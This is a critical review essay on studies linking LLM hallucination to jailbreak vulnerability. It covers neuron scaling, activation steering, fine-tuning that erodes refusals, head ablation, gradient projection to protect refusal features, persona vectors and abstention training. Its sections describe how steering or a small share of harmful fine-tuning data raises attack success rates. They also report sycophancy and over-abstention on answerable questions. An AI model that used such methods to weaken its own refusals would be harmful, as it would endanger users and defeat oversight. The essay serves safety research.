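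In six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the selected neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. Probes that used them correctly classified 70% to 84% of answers to TriviaQA questions, compared with 56% to 68% for probes that used the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, they reached 72% to 97% for five of the models but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, below the 51% for random neurons.

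The probe alone can't establish over-compliance, because the model gave an answer in every training example. A neuron that tracked only readiness to answer should be about equally active in true and false answers, so the probe would be unlikely to select it. The neurons it did select might instead respond to unfamiliar facts. The argument for over-compliance therefore depends on what happened when the researchers changed the neurons' activity.

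### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor between 0 and 3. A factor of 0 silences the neurons, 1 leaves the model as it was, and 3 triples their activity. They ran four tests of compliance at different settings:

- whether the model answers a question with a false premise instead of correcting it
- whether it adopts made-up facts from a passage in the prompt
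- whether it abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt
- whether it gives harmful help when a jailbreak prompt accompanies each of 390 forbidden questions.

GPT-4o judged the jailbreak replies, and the compliance rate on this test is the ASR.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, going from silenced neurons to tripled ones raises compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones (own arithmetic). The averages combine all four tests, so they don't give the size of the jailbreak effect alone.

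In some models, compliance didn't rise steadily but fluctuated or dipped at intermediate settings on the false-premise and jailbreak tests. As the scaling factor rose, Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, gave in to users' doubts more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling pushes a model's internal activity outside its normal range. That is plausible, but it makes the rest of the curve harder to interpret, because abnormal activity could weaken refusals without making the model more ready to comply in general. Scaling the same number of random neurons would help separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but describe no such control for the scaling tests.

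The test with made-up facts is also an odd measure of failure. It uses passages from FaithEval, a benchmark of how closely models follow the text they receive, and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passage. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of FaithEval passage but counts following it as correct and contradicting it as a hallucination. The same reply would therefore count as over-compliance in one study and as faithfulness in the other. The false-premise and jailbreak tests fit the account better, and failures on the two generally rise together, which is the account's best evidence from this experiment.

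### What later tests of the neurons found

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They report detection as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance. On the original Gemma, the probes reached 0.81 for TriviaQA, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for questions from web searches. So the detection result replicates, though only weakly on the web questions.

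The identity of the neurons is much less certain. Of the 22 neurons that the probes selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the probes had left out. When two neurons are strongly correlated, a penalty on non-zero weights tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two selections (the neurons in both divided by the neurons in either) was only 0.45 to 0.69. A shared control could still exist, spread over a larger group of neurons. But watching or freezing the few selected neurons during fine-tuning might accomplish little if the neurons correlated with them can serve the same function.

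Cavus and colleagues also silenced the neurons. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% for Gemma on TriviaQA, and from 48.6% to 47.7% for the medical model on biomedical questions. Both drops were statistically significant. The researchers interpret this as support for causal control, but the loss of accuracy is at first surprising if the neurons produce false answers.

Over-compliance is one possible explanation for the 2.4-point drop, because the scoring counts an explicit refusal as a wrong answer. A more cautious model would lose the points it got from lucky guesses and gain none for admitting it doesn't know. If one guess in ten was right, replacing guesses with refusals on 24 of every 100 questions would produce the whole drop (own arithmetic). Counting the refusals would show whether this happened.

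General damage to the model is another explanation, and several details favour it. Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points for Gemma and 1.9 for the medical model. The random-neuron baseline for Gemma was 48.2%, 1.4 points below normal, so the selected neurons account for only about one extra point (own arithmetic). Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the model's other abilities survived, and acknowledge that they can't rule out general degradation. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the probe's penalty partly by the model's TriviaQA performance with the neurons suppressed, which favours neurons that can be suppressed harmlessly. The re-examination used a fixed penalty, so it didn't favour such neurons in this way.

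Cavus and colleagues tested only question answering, with no harmful requests, false premises or expressions of doubt, so their experiments do not bear on jailbreaks. Their work supports using the neurons to detect hallucinations, but the evidence linking the neurons to harmful compliance still comes from the original scaling tests.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect on false answers. They trained probes on five models in six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Silencing the selected neurons in three of the models changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06. No setting produced a statistically significant change or one as large as a full point. The probes also transferred poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.783 in the area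 they were trained on and 0.563 in the others.

This is strong evidence against a few neurons controlling wrong answers of every kind, but it doesn't test readiness to answer very well. In five of the six areas, the model has to choose an option or assign a label, such as whether a financial statement is positive. Refusing is rarely the right response to such a task, so a model that answers more readily has few chances to make extra mistakes. Vaddi and Vaddi note that the earlier scaling effects were on compliance rather than factual accuracy.

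### Steering each behaviour and measuring the other

The neuron studies start with hallucination and look for its wider effects. Siu and colleagues intervened on hallucination and refusal separately and measured what else changed. Their benchmark covers 18 datasets, and their main tests apply five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

A typical method takes its steering direction from the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as correct and hallucinated answers. Siu and colleagues steered both hallucination and refusal downwards. Reducing refusal makes the model less safe, but they chose that direction because earlier work had found that steering refusal upwards makes models refuse everything.

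Side effects are summarised as the root mean square of the changes across datasets, so changes of +4 and −4 points give 4, not 0. The table shows the results in percentage points, combined over methods and models.

| Behaviour measured | Change when steering hallucination | Change when steering refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | (target) |
| Hallucination | (target) | 3.2 |
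| Bias | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 4.2 | 12.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Truthfulness about misconceptions, and faithful rephrasing | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 9.7 |

If a single control governed both failures, the numbers in the first two rows should have been much larger. The 0.8 is weak evidence, however, because the unsteered models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, so steering could reduce compliance almost no further. The hallucination steering was also often ineffective, and on Gemma and Qwen it barely changed the rate of unsupported factual claims. Repeating the test with jailbreak prompts that succeed about half the time would be much more informative.

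The other direction offers a better test, because some of the refusal steering worked very well. On validation prompts, two methods raised ASR to between 54% and 80%, while the other three left it below 7%. The 3.2-point change in hallucination combines the results of all five methods. Even if the three weak methods contributed nothing, the two strong ones would have changed hallucination by only about 5 points (own arithmetic). That is perhaps a tenth of the rise in ASR, which was at least 49 points, whereas in the worked example harmful compliance and fabrication both rose by 30 points.

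The hallucination score combines several kinds of error and includes some questions the model should answer, so it dilutes any effect on unanswerable questions. Even so, the gap is large enough that a single general readiness to answer is unlikely to control both failures. Refusing harmful requests seems to depend on something a model can lose without a comparable rise in invented facts.

Removing refusal made models noticeably more sycophantic, which suggests a narrower version of the account. Agreeing with a user is also a way of complying, so readiness to please may link helping with harmful requests more closely to sycophancy than to factual errors.

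One result counts against the over-compliance argument. Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce hallucinations about a supplied text, applying the steering only to prompts that resembled its target. The model became partially jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements. This fits the trade-off view, which attributes such results to overlapping internal components, better than the idea that less hallucination means more caution.

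Siu and colleagues conclude that side effects depend on the combination of steering method, model and target behaviour. Hallucination steering moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. On Llama, two methods reduced unsupported factual claims, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. If one shared mechanism caused these side effects, they should have been far more consistent.

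Siu and colleagues' tentative explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so directions for unrelated concepts overlap. Suppose the direction for less hallucination has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction for refusal in one model and −0.2 in another. Moving 5 units towards less hallucination would move the first model 1 unit towards refusal and the second 1 unit away from it (own arithmetic). The two behaviours would be linked in both models, but in opposite ways and without a common purpose. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't isolate the overlapping features.

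### From a fixed model to new weights

The scaling results from a fixed model suggest that turning up one internal control increases both fabrication and harmful compliance. Even if that is right, fine-tuning could still move the two failures in opposite directions, because it changes many things besides that control. In a hypothetical example, a training run raises readiness to answer by one unit, which adds 10 points to both rates. If the training data also include refusals of harmful requests, and these cut harmful compliance by 25 points, then fabrication rises by 10 points and harmful compliance falls by 15.

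Whether real training uses the control is a separate question. Gao and colleagues ranked all neurons by how much their weights changed during instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The ranks ran from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so they had changed less than most. Probes trained on the finished assistants also detected hallucinations in the original text predictors, which suggests that the neurons had this role before instruction tuning.

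Instruction tuning can greatly change when a model answers and when it declines. If it does so while leaving these neurons' weights nearly unchanged, then training adjusts that behaviour mainly by changing other weights. The neurons could still transmit the change, because their activity also depends on earlier layers. Researchers could test this by measuring the neurons' activity in a fine-tuned model, resetting it to its level before fine-tuning, and checking whether fabrication and harmful compliance both return to their earlier rates.

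Fine-tuning provides some direct evidence. In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026), further training that made models comply with harmful requests also made them fabricate information about non-existent things almost every time, as we would expect if both failures come from answering too readily. A short additional round of training that rewarded models for acknowledging they couldn't fulfil a request substantially reduced the fabrication but left most of the harmful compliance in place. Training that rewards answering in general can therefore worsen both failures, but training a model to admit ignorance does not necessarily restore its refusals.

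## The argument that reducing hallucination weakens refusal

When a model refuses, it withholds information, some of which may be harmless and true. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that if the same internal components suppress both dangerous instructions and ordinary facts, an edit that releases the facts will also release the instructions. They were inspired by Jin and colleagues' work on a shared optimisation process, but they predict the opposite relation, in which jailbreak vulnerability rises as hallucination falls.

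They count false content as a hallucination when the model has access to the correct facts but, for example, retrieves the wrong one. Reducing hallucination in this sense means getting the model to output the correct facts it already has access to. The definition excludes fabrications on subjects the model has no information about, and the readiness-to-answer account is mainly about those fabrications.

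Other work supports the premise that refusals can suppress harmless information. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), stronger safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts, often because the wording resembles something risky. Mahmoud and colleagues illustrate the premise with a question about crime rates by race, which the ordinary model declines to discuss and a "truth-seeking" version answers with statistics for six groups. But all six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, which is unlikely in real statistics, so the second model may well have invented them, in which case it was more forthcoming but no more truthful.

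An older result is only weak evidence that learning to refuse suppresses facts. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by 25% on average, but most of the drop came from the supervised fine-tuning stage, in which models imitate example answers.

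### Steering towards the truth

Mahmoud and colleagues first tested two existing methods for making models more truthful by changing their internal activations while they answer. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens the attention heads associated with truthful answers, where heads are attention computations that run in parallel within each layer. TruthX learns a "truthful" direction and pushes the model's activations along it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods raised TruthfulQA accuracy, but they also raised the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

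For a third test, they trained their own steering direction on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights. The added matrix had rank 1, so it could push a layer's output along only one line. Multiplying its effect by a positive coefficient steers the model towards hallucination, and a negative coefficient steers it away.

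| Coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench ASR | StrongReject ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

These results are the strongest evidence for a trade-off. Three methods of increasing truthfulness all made the same model easier to jailbreak, and with the third, stronger steering produced larger changes in both truthfulness and ASR. Damage to the model is a weaker explanation for the rising ASR, because a damaged model should also get worse at factual questions.

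Refusal weakens sharply only under strong steering, though. Between 0 and −2, accuracy rises by 1.2 points and AdvBench ASR by 1.4. Between −2 and −5, accuracy rises by another 10.5 points, but ASR rises by 72.6 (own arithmetic), and the model loses most of its refusals. A developer could therefore have made a small gain in accuracy with only a small loss of safety.

The accuracy column is also hard to interpret because Mahmoud and colleagues don't define the measure. The unmodified model scores 14.4% in this column. In their fine-tuning tests, the same model scores 34.8% on MC1, the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25% (own arithmetic), so the 14.4% probably comes from another format.

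It is also unclear how many of the test questions had not been used to train the steering direction. The researchers mention 800 held-out samples, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so unless some samples share a question, only 17 would remain for training. If the training and test questions overlapped, part of the gain could come from steering away from the specific wrong answers used in training.

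Strong steering calls for a coherence control, a check that the model still behaves normally on ordinary requests. Mahmoud and colleagues report none, and they don't compare their direction with a random one of the same size. In their appendix, two of the harmful replies produced under this steering begin with "I'm't excited" and "I'm'd be happy". The text after these openings is mostly fluent, but the garbled words show that the steering disturbed more than the model's truthfulness. The eager tone suggests that the direction may also affect how willing the model is to please.

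One of the ITI examples also suggests that the judge may count harmless replies as successful attacks. The reply gives ordinary campfire advice, such as using a fire pit and watching the flames. One example doesn't discredit the ASR figures, but replies like this may account for some of the increase.

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran ITI on the chat versions of Llama 2 and describe the same trend in larger models. With ITI, AdvBench ASR was 26.0% for the 7B model, 8.9% for the 13B model and 20.6% for the 70B model. They don't report the unsteered models' ASR alongside these figures, so it isn't possible to tell how much of each rate is due to ITI.

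Siu and colleagues provide the closest independent test, and they did control for coherence. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much steering changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions. They discarded any setting with an average above 0.1. Under this limit, steering against hallucination produced the 0.8-point change in refusal described earlier. ASR started too low to fall much, but it could have risen by more than 95 points, so the small change is informative about the trade-off.

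Much of the hallucination steering in that study was weak, so the study doesn't rule out a trade-off for larger reductions in hallucination. Siu and colleagues report that successful reductions generally had few side effects. When they removed the limit, steering became more effective, but its side effects often more than doubled. The partially jailbroken Llama described earlier also came from a setting without the limit. The two studies are compatible if modest steering towards factual accuracy has few side effects and strong steering disrupts many behaviours, including refusal.

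### Finding the shared heads

To explain the trade-off, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. They used head ablation, which multiplies one head's output by a factor below 1, or by 0 to silence it, and observed how the answer changed.

The test requires a question with one right and one wrong answer. Let P be the probability that the intact model gives to an answer, and P′ the probability after ablation. The calculation has three steps:

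1. Find how much ablation lowers the log-probability of the right answer: I_right = log P(right) − log P′(right).
2. Do the same for the wrong answer: I_wrong = log P(wrong) − log P′(wrong).
3. Subtract the first from the second: C = I_wrong − I_right.

C is the head's contrastive influence score. It is positive when silencing the head hurts the wrong answer more than the right one, which means that the head supports the wrong answer. A negative score means that the head supports the right answer.

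Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the wrong one 0.60, and silencing a head changes these to 0.45 and 0.40. Then I_right is about −0.41, I_wrong is about 0.41, and C is 0.81 (own arithmetic), so this is a "hallucination head". The score depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If silencing the head had instead reduced both probabilities to 0.03, C would still be 0.69, even though the model would probably give neither answer.

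To study refusal, the researchers replaced the right and wrong answers with a refusal and a harmful reply to the same request. They report notable overlap between hallucination heads and refusal heads in the base model. Steering towards truthfulness weakened the influence of both groups, as expected if they share a mechanism.

The overlap could also come from the test format. In both experiments, the model had to choose between two options labelled A and B by replying with one letter. Any head that helps the model choose between lettered options could score high in both, whether or not it has anything to do with truth or harm. In the two sample prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues print, the desirable option is A, and they don't mention shuffling the order. An arithmetic quiz in the same format would provide a baseline. If arithmetic heads overlapped with refusal heads just as much, the overlap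 would not be evidence of a specific link between hallucination and refusal.

Some overlap would also occur by chance. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two groups of 200 heads chosen at random would share about 39 on average (our calculation). Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how large their groups are.

The choice of prompts also makes one of their findings partly circular. They searched for refusal heads with 157 StrongReject prompts, which they selected because their steering had already jailbroken the model on them. It is therefore unsurprising that the same steering weakened the heads that support refusal on those prompts.

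They then intervened on the 20 heads with the most overlap, replacing their activations in the base model and increasing the relative contribution of non-refusal heads. ASR rose substantially, so the combined change broke refusal. If the argument is right, the model should also have become more truthful, but they report only ASR for this test. It would be useful to compare this result with the effect of disabling 20 refusal heads that have no role in hallucination. The case for a common mechanism would be much stronger if ASR rose equally in both tests but TruthfulQA accuracy improved only after the intervention on the shared heads.

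### Fine-tuning moved one measure almost alone

Other researchers had already found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Mahmoud and colleagues extend their explanation to this case. They suggest that training on a task reduces the activity of hallucination heads, which improves performance but also weakens refusal, because refusal relies on some of the same heads.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In further runs, they mixed in 10% harmful instructions paired with harmful replies. If the explanation is right, the weaker refusals should come with higher truthfulness scores.

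| Model and training | AdvBench ASR | TruthfulQA MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.77% | 34.8% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning, harmless data | 9.23% | 34.6% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning, 10% harmful | 85.96% | 34.5% |
| Llama, LoRA, harmless data | 2.88% | 33.2% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.19% | 47.3% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning, harmless data | 0.19% | 47.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning, 10% harmful | 25.96% | 47.6% |
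| Qwen, LoRA, harmless data | 0.58% | 43.8% |
| Qwen, LoRA, 10% harmful | 14.04% | 36.3% |

In the ordinary runs, jailbreak vulnerability rose while hallucination barely changed. The ASR percentages are consistent with a set of 520 prompts, which would mean that fine-tuning Llama on harmless data raised the number of harmful replies from 4 to 48. MC1 fell by about 2 questions out of 817 (own arithmetic). When the data included harmful examples, ASR rose by 85 points and MC1 again barely changed. Training on harmful replies is enough to explain that rise without a mechanism shared with hallucination.

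The LoRA runs fit the trade-off even less well. On Qwen with harmful examples, ASR rose by nearly 14 points while MC1 fell by 11, so both failures became more common. On Llama with harmless data, LoRA reached 80.8% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 59.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, yet it weakened refusals less. If models learned the task by suppressing heads that also support refusal, we would expect the run that learned it better to refuse less.

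These results show that weaker refusals after fine-tuning don't have to come from greater truthfulness. They don't contradict the steering experiment, because steering pushed the model directly away from false answers and fine-tuning didn't. MC1 could also miss a change in free-form answers, since it tests only which of the listed options the model prefers.

### Keeping refusal out of the update

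Mahmoud and colleagues try to let the model learn a task without changing how it refuses. Their remedy uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A single head may carry several kinds of information, and they hope the SAE will assign them to separate features.

They trained the SAE on the output of the attention layers, using a billion tokens of web text and chat. They used about 200 harmful requests paired with refusals to find the features that most influence refusal. To find hallucination features, they paired 500 CommonsenseQA questions with randomly chosen wrong answers. They discarded any feature that appeared in both groups, and the remaining refusal features define a set of directions to protect.

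At each training step, they remove from the gradient the part that lies along the protected directions:

g⊥ = g − Π(g),

where g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto those directions. For example, if the refusal direction is (2, 1) and the gradient is (0, 5), the projection is (2, 1). Subtracting it leaves (−2, 4), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction (own arithmetic).

The formula doesn't guarantee that an update avoids the refusal direction. SAE features are directions in activations, whereas a gradient lists changes to weights, and the formula doesn't specify how to convert one into the other. The experiments also used AdamW, a variant of Adam. In this example, its first step would move both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 1). Some movement along the refusal direction can therefore return after the projection.

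The method worked well in practice. On Llama fine-tuned with harmless data, AdvBench ASR was 0.58%, slightly below its level before fine-tuning, and MC1 was 36.5%. With 10% harmful examples, ASR was 4.04%, compared with 55.19% for LoRA. On Qwen, ASR was zero in both cases, and MC1 rose to 49.3% with harmless data and 50.2% with harmful examples included.

As a control, Mahmoud and colleagues protected 100 random features per layer instead of the refusal features. With harmful examples in the data, this left ASR at 40.0% on Llama and 12.9% on Qwen, so the choice of features made a large difference. A feature that seems relevant doesn't always have an effect, though. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, a study of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, one SAE feature distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering that feature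 alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

The claimed gain in task performance is too large. Mahmoud and colleagues report that Llama's average accuracy on seven tasks was 56.15% with ordinary fine-tuning and 75.09% with their method, a gain of about 19 points. But the seven scores for ordinary fine-tuning average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. The Qwen table has a similar error. It gives an average of 61.26% for scores that average 70.0%, so the gain is about 4 points, not nearly 13 (own arithmetic). The Llama error remains in a revision from January 2026. Mahmoud and colleagues published the paper that March in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and left the central claim of a trade-off unchanged in the abstract.

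LoRA is a fairer baseline than ordinary fine-tuning because the proposed method also trains LoRA matrices. When Llama was fine-tuned on harmless data, the method lowered average task accuracy from LoRA's 76.4% to 75.1% and ASR from 2.88% to 0.58%, or from 15 harmful replies to 3 (own arithmetic). The reduction in ASR is small when the data are harmless and large when they contain harmful examples.

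The remedy's results fit poorly with the argument that motivated it. Protecting refusal gave a higher MC1 than LoRA on Llama with harmless data and on Qwen with both kinds of data, and it lowered ASR in each case. If better factual answers required weaker refusals, the two measures shouldn't have improved together. The heads may still carry both kinds of information, but if so, training can evidently change one without sacrificing the other.

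### Training models to abstain

Steering makes a model more truthful by making correct answers more likely. Developers can also reduce false answers by training a model to abstain, which means declining questions it can't answer correctly. Abstention training makes the model decline more often, so the trade-off argument is no reason to expect weaker refusals of harmful requests.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) found that abstention training can make models abstain too often. It tested two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned with a method called Trust-Align, on 1,000 questions with retrieved documents.

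| Model | Correct abstention, before → after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |

After fine-tuning, the smaller model abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which it had previously answered correctly. Those roughly 171 questions account for most of the roughly 185 correct answers it lost overall (own arithmetic). The 395 questions were not especially hard, since other systems answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions. The training mainly made the model abstain more often, with little ability to distinguish which questions it should decline.

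Such a large loss isn't inevitable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a method that makes reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, abstain more often on unanswerable questions. In most settings, their accuracy on answerable questions stayed close to its original level. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* criticises training methods that assume truthfulness and helpfulness conflict on every example or on none. Averages over a whole dataset could therefore hide that the two goals agree on some examples and conflict on others.

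Training models to reason better often makes them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from and found that the reasoning models were more accurate but worse at abstaining, even in subjects covered in their training, such as mathematics. Giving one model a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and declined on another.

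The reasoning models make fewer errors only on answerable questions, and they invent answers more often on unanswerable ones. Because they give more correct answers and decline less, this can look like the trade-off that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. If the models' refusals of harmful requests also weakened, a researcher would report a trade-off after testing answerable questions, but a rise in both failures after testing unanswerable ones.

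The loss of abstention also seems to depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models write at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, which wastes effort when they should abstain. Further fine-tuning that rewarded efficient reasoning made them abstain more reliably.

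Declining unanswerable questions and declining harmful requests may require different abilities. *Behind Harmful Compliance* showed that training a model to say when it can't fulfil a request can leave most of its harmful compliance unchanged. Running AdvBench on the two Trust-Align models and the models they came from would directly test whether reducing hallucination weakens refusal. Trust-Align training sharply reduced fabrication without improving factual accuracy, so a rise in ASR would be hard to attribute to freed information, and a fall would suggest that the models' increased tendency to decline extends to harmful requests.

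## What fine-tuning runs that measured both behaviours found

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fixed weights. Jin and colleagues changed prompts and decoding, Gao and colleagues scaled neurons, and Mahmoud and colleagues got their clearest results from steering. The remaining position is that these results don't establish what fine-tuning will do, because the relation between hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability depends on the training data, the training method and the model. Testing that position requires fine-tuning models and then measuring more than one behaviour.

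Fine-tuning runs that measure hallucination rarely also measure attack success rate (ASR). More often they include a test for malice, which checks whether the model expresses a wish to deceive or hurt people when answering ordinary questions. A model that never does so may still write a phishing email in response to a cleverly worded prompt, so results on malice are only indirect evidence about jailbreak vulnerability.

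### How to measure a trait inside a model

Much of this work relies on persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to one trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

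1. Write a prompt that brings out the trait and an opposite prompt that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts. They used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction.
3. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
4. For each remaining answer, average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote.
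5. Subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for the answers with it.

In symbols, v = h₊ − h₋, where h₊ and h₋ are the two averages. Researchers can then use v for steering.

The same direction can also be used to assess training data before fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used persona vectors to measure how far each of 20 datasets, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, moved the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along eight trait directions. Within a subject, wronger data scored higher on dishonesty, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. Overconfidence rose at every level in all four subjects, and machiavellianism rose too. False statements can therefore carry signals of bad character as well as bad information, which is a possible route from training on falsehoods to other failures. However, the scores only ranked datasets within a subject. The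 sports data scored below zero on dishonesty even at their wrongest, so no single cut-off would separate safe data from unsafe data.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on advice written in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinatory character, then tested them on subjects outside the training data. All three characters carried over, but the evil one carried over much more weakly. If fabrication is easier to instil than malice, the two can rise at different rates even when the same data increase both.

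### Adding a trait during training to keep it out of the weights

Tang and colleagues tested preventative steering, which uses persona vectors to add an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights learn less of it. Suppose fitting the training texts requires a trait level of 10 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning has to raise the level by 8. If steering supplies 6 of that, the weights need to supply only 2, and the level drops to 4 when the steering stops (own illustration).

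The audit varied the steering strength from 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) to 3. The table shows the HarmBench ASR at strengths 0 and 3 for the hallucination data, with the unsteered sycophancy runs for comparison.

| Model | ASR, sycophancy data | ASR, hallucination data | ASR, hallucination data with steering | Hallucination score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
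| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores for the targeted traits from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. After training on the hallucination data, all three models fabricated almost constantly and gave in to most attacks. Adding steering to that training removed most of the vulnerability to attacks but little of the hallucination, so the two failures can be separated even when one training run produces both. Both steered Qwen models still hallucinated heavily, but they gave in to far fewer attacks than the versions trained on sycophancy data.

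The sycophancy runs showed the opposite pattern. On Llama, steering cut the sycophancy score to 27.9%, a much larger drop than it achieved for hallucination on any model, but HarmBench ASR rose only slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. The size of a trait's drop is evidently a poor guide to how much refusal changes.

A single internal quantity with two thresholds could produce the same numbers, so they don't show that hallucination and harmful compliance have separate causes. For example, if a model fabricates whenever that quantity is above 3 but helps with harmful requests only when it is above 6, lowering it from 8 to 4 would restore refusals without reducing fabrication (own illustration). The steering results fit this pattern, because most of the fall in ASR came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model.

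Under the two-threshold explanation, a model should never comply with harmful requests while hallucinating at its normal rate. Two of Siu and colleagues' refusal-steering methods came close to producing such a model, raising ASR above 50% with little change in hallucination. A single quantity therefore can't govern both failures in general, though it might describe the effect of this particular hallucination data.

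The amount of hallucination left after steering may depend on how researchers apply the steering. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each phrased in 20 ways. Accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but hallucination also rose. They had predicted this because, to the model, a true fact it has never seen resembles a fabrication. Training can therefore teach the model the individual facts or make it more willing to state things it is unsure of.

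With preventative steering, hallucination returned to its baseline of about 20 on a 100-point scale, and accuracy on the new facts was still 79%. Subtracting the direction after training reduced hallucination just as much but left accuracy at 37%. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, whereas Tang and colleagues steered only one. Chen and Arditi also trained on true facts, which are milder material than the deliberate fabrications Tang and colleagues used. Either difference could explain why hallucination returned to normal in the first study but stayed at 77.3% on the same model in the second. Chen and Arditi didn't measure refusals. Steering every layer while training on the hallucination data might reduce hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability together, and that run would take little compute.

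The audit has other weaknesses. Tang and colleagues don't report ASR for the original models, so the size of any rise caused by the hallucination data is unknown. Each point comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. On Llama, ASR was lowest (14.5%) at a steering strength of 2.25 and rose again to 22.0% at a strength of 3. That rise could be an effect of excessive steering or noise. The layer to steer in the larger Qwen model was chosen by scaling up the choice for the smaller one, so a better layer may exist.

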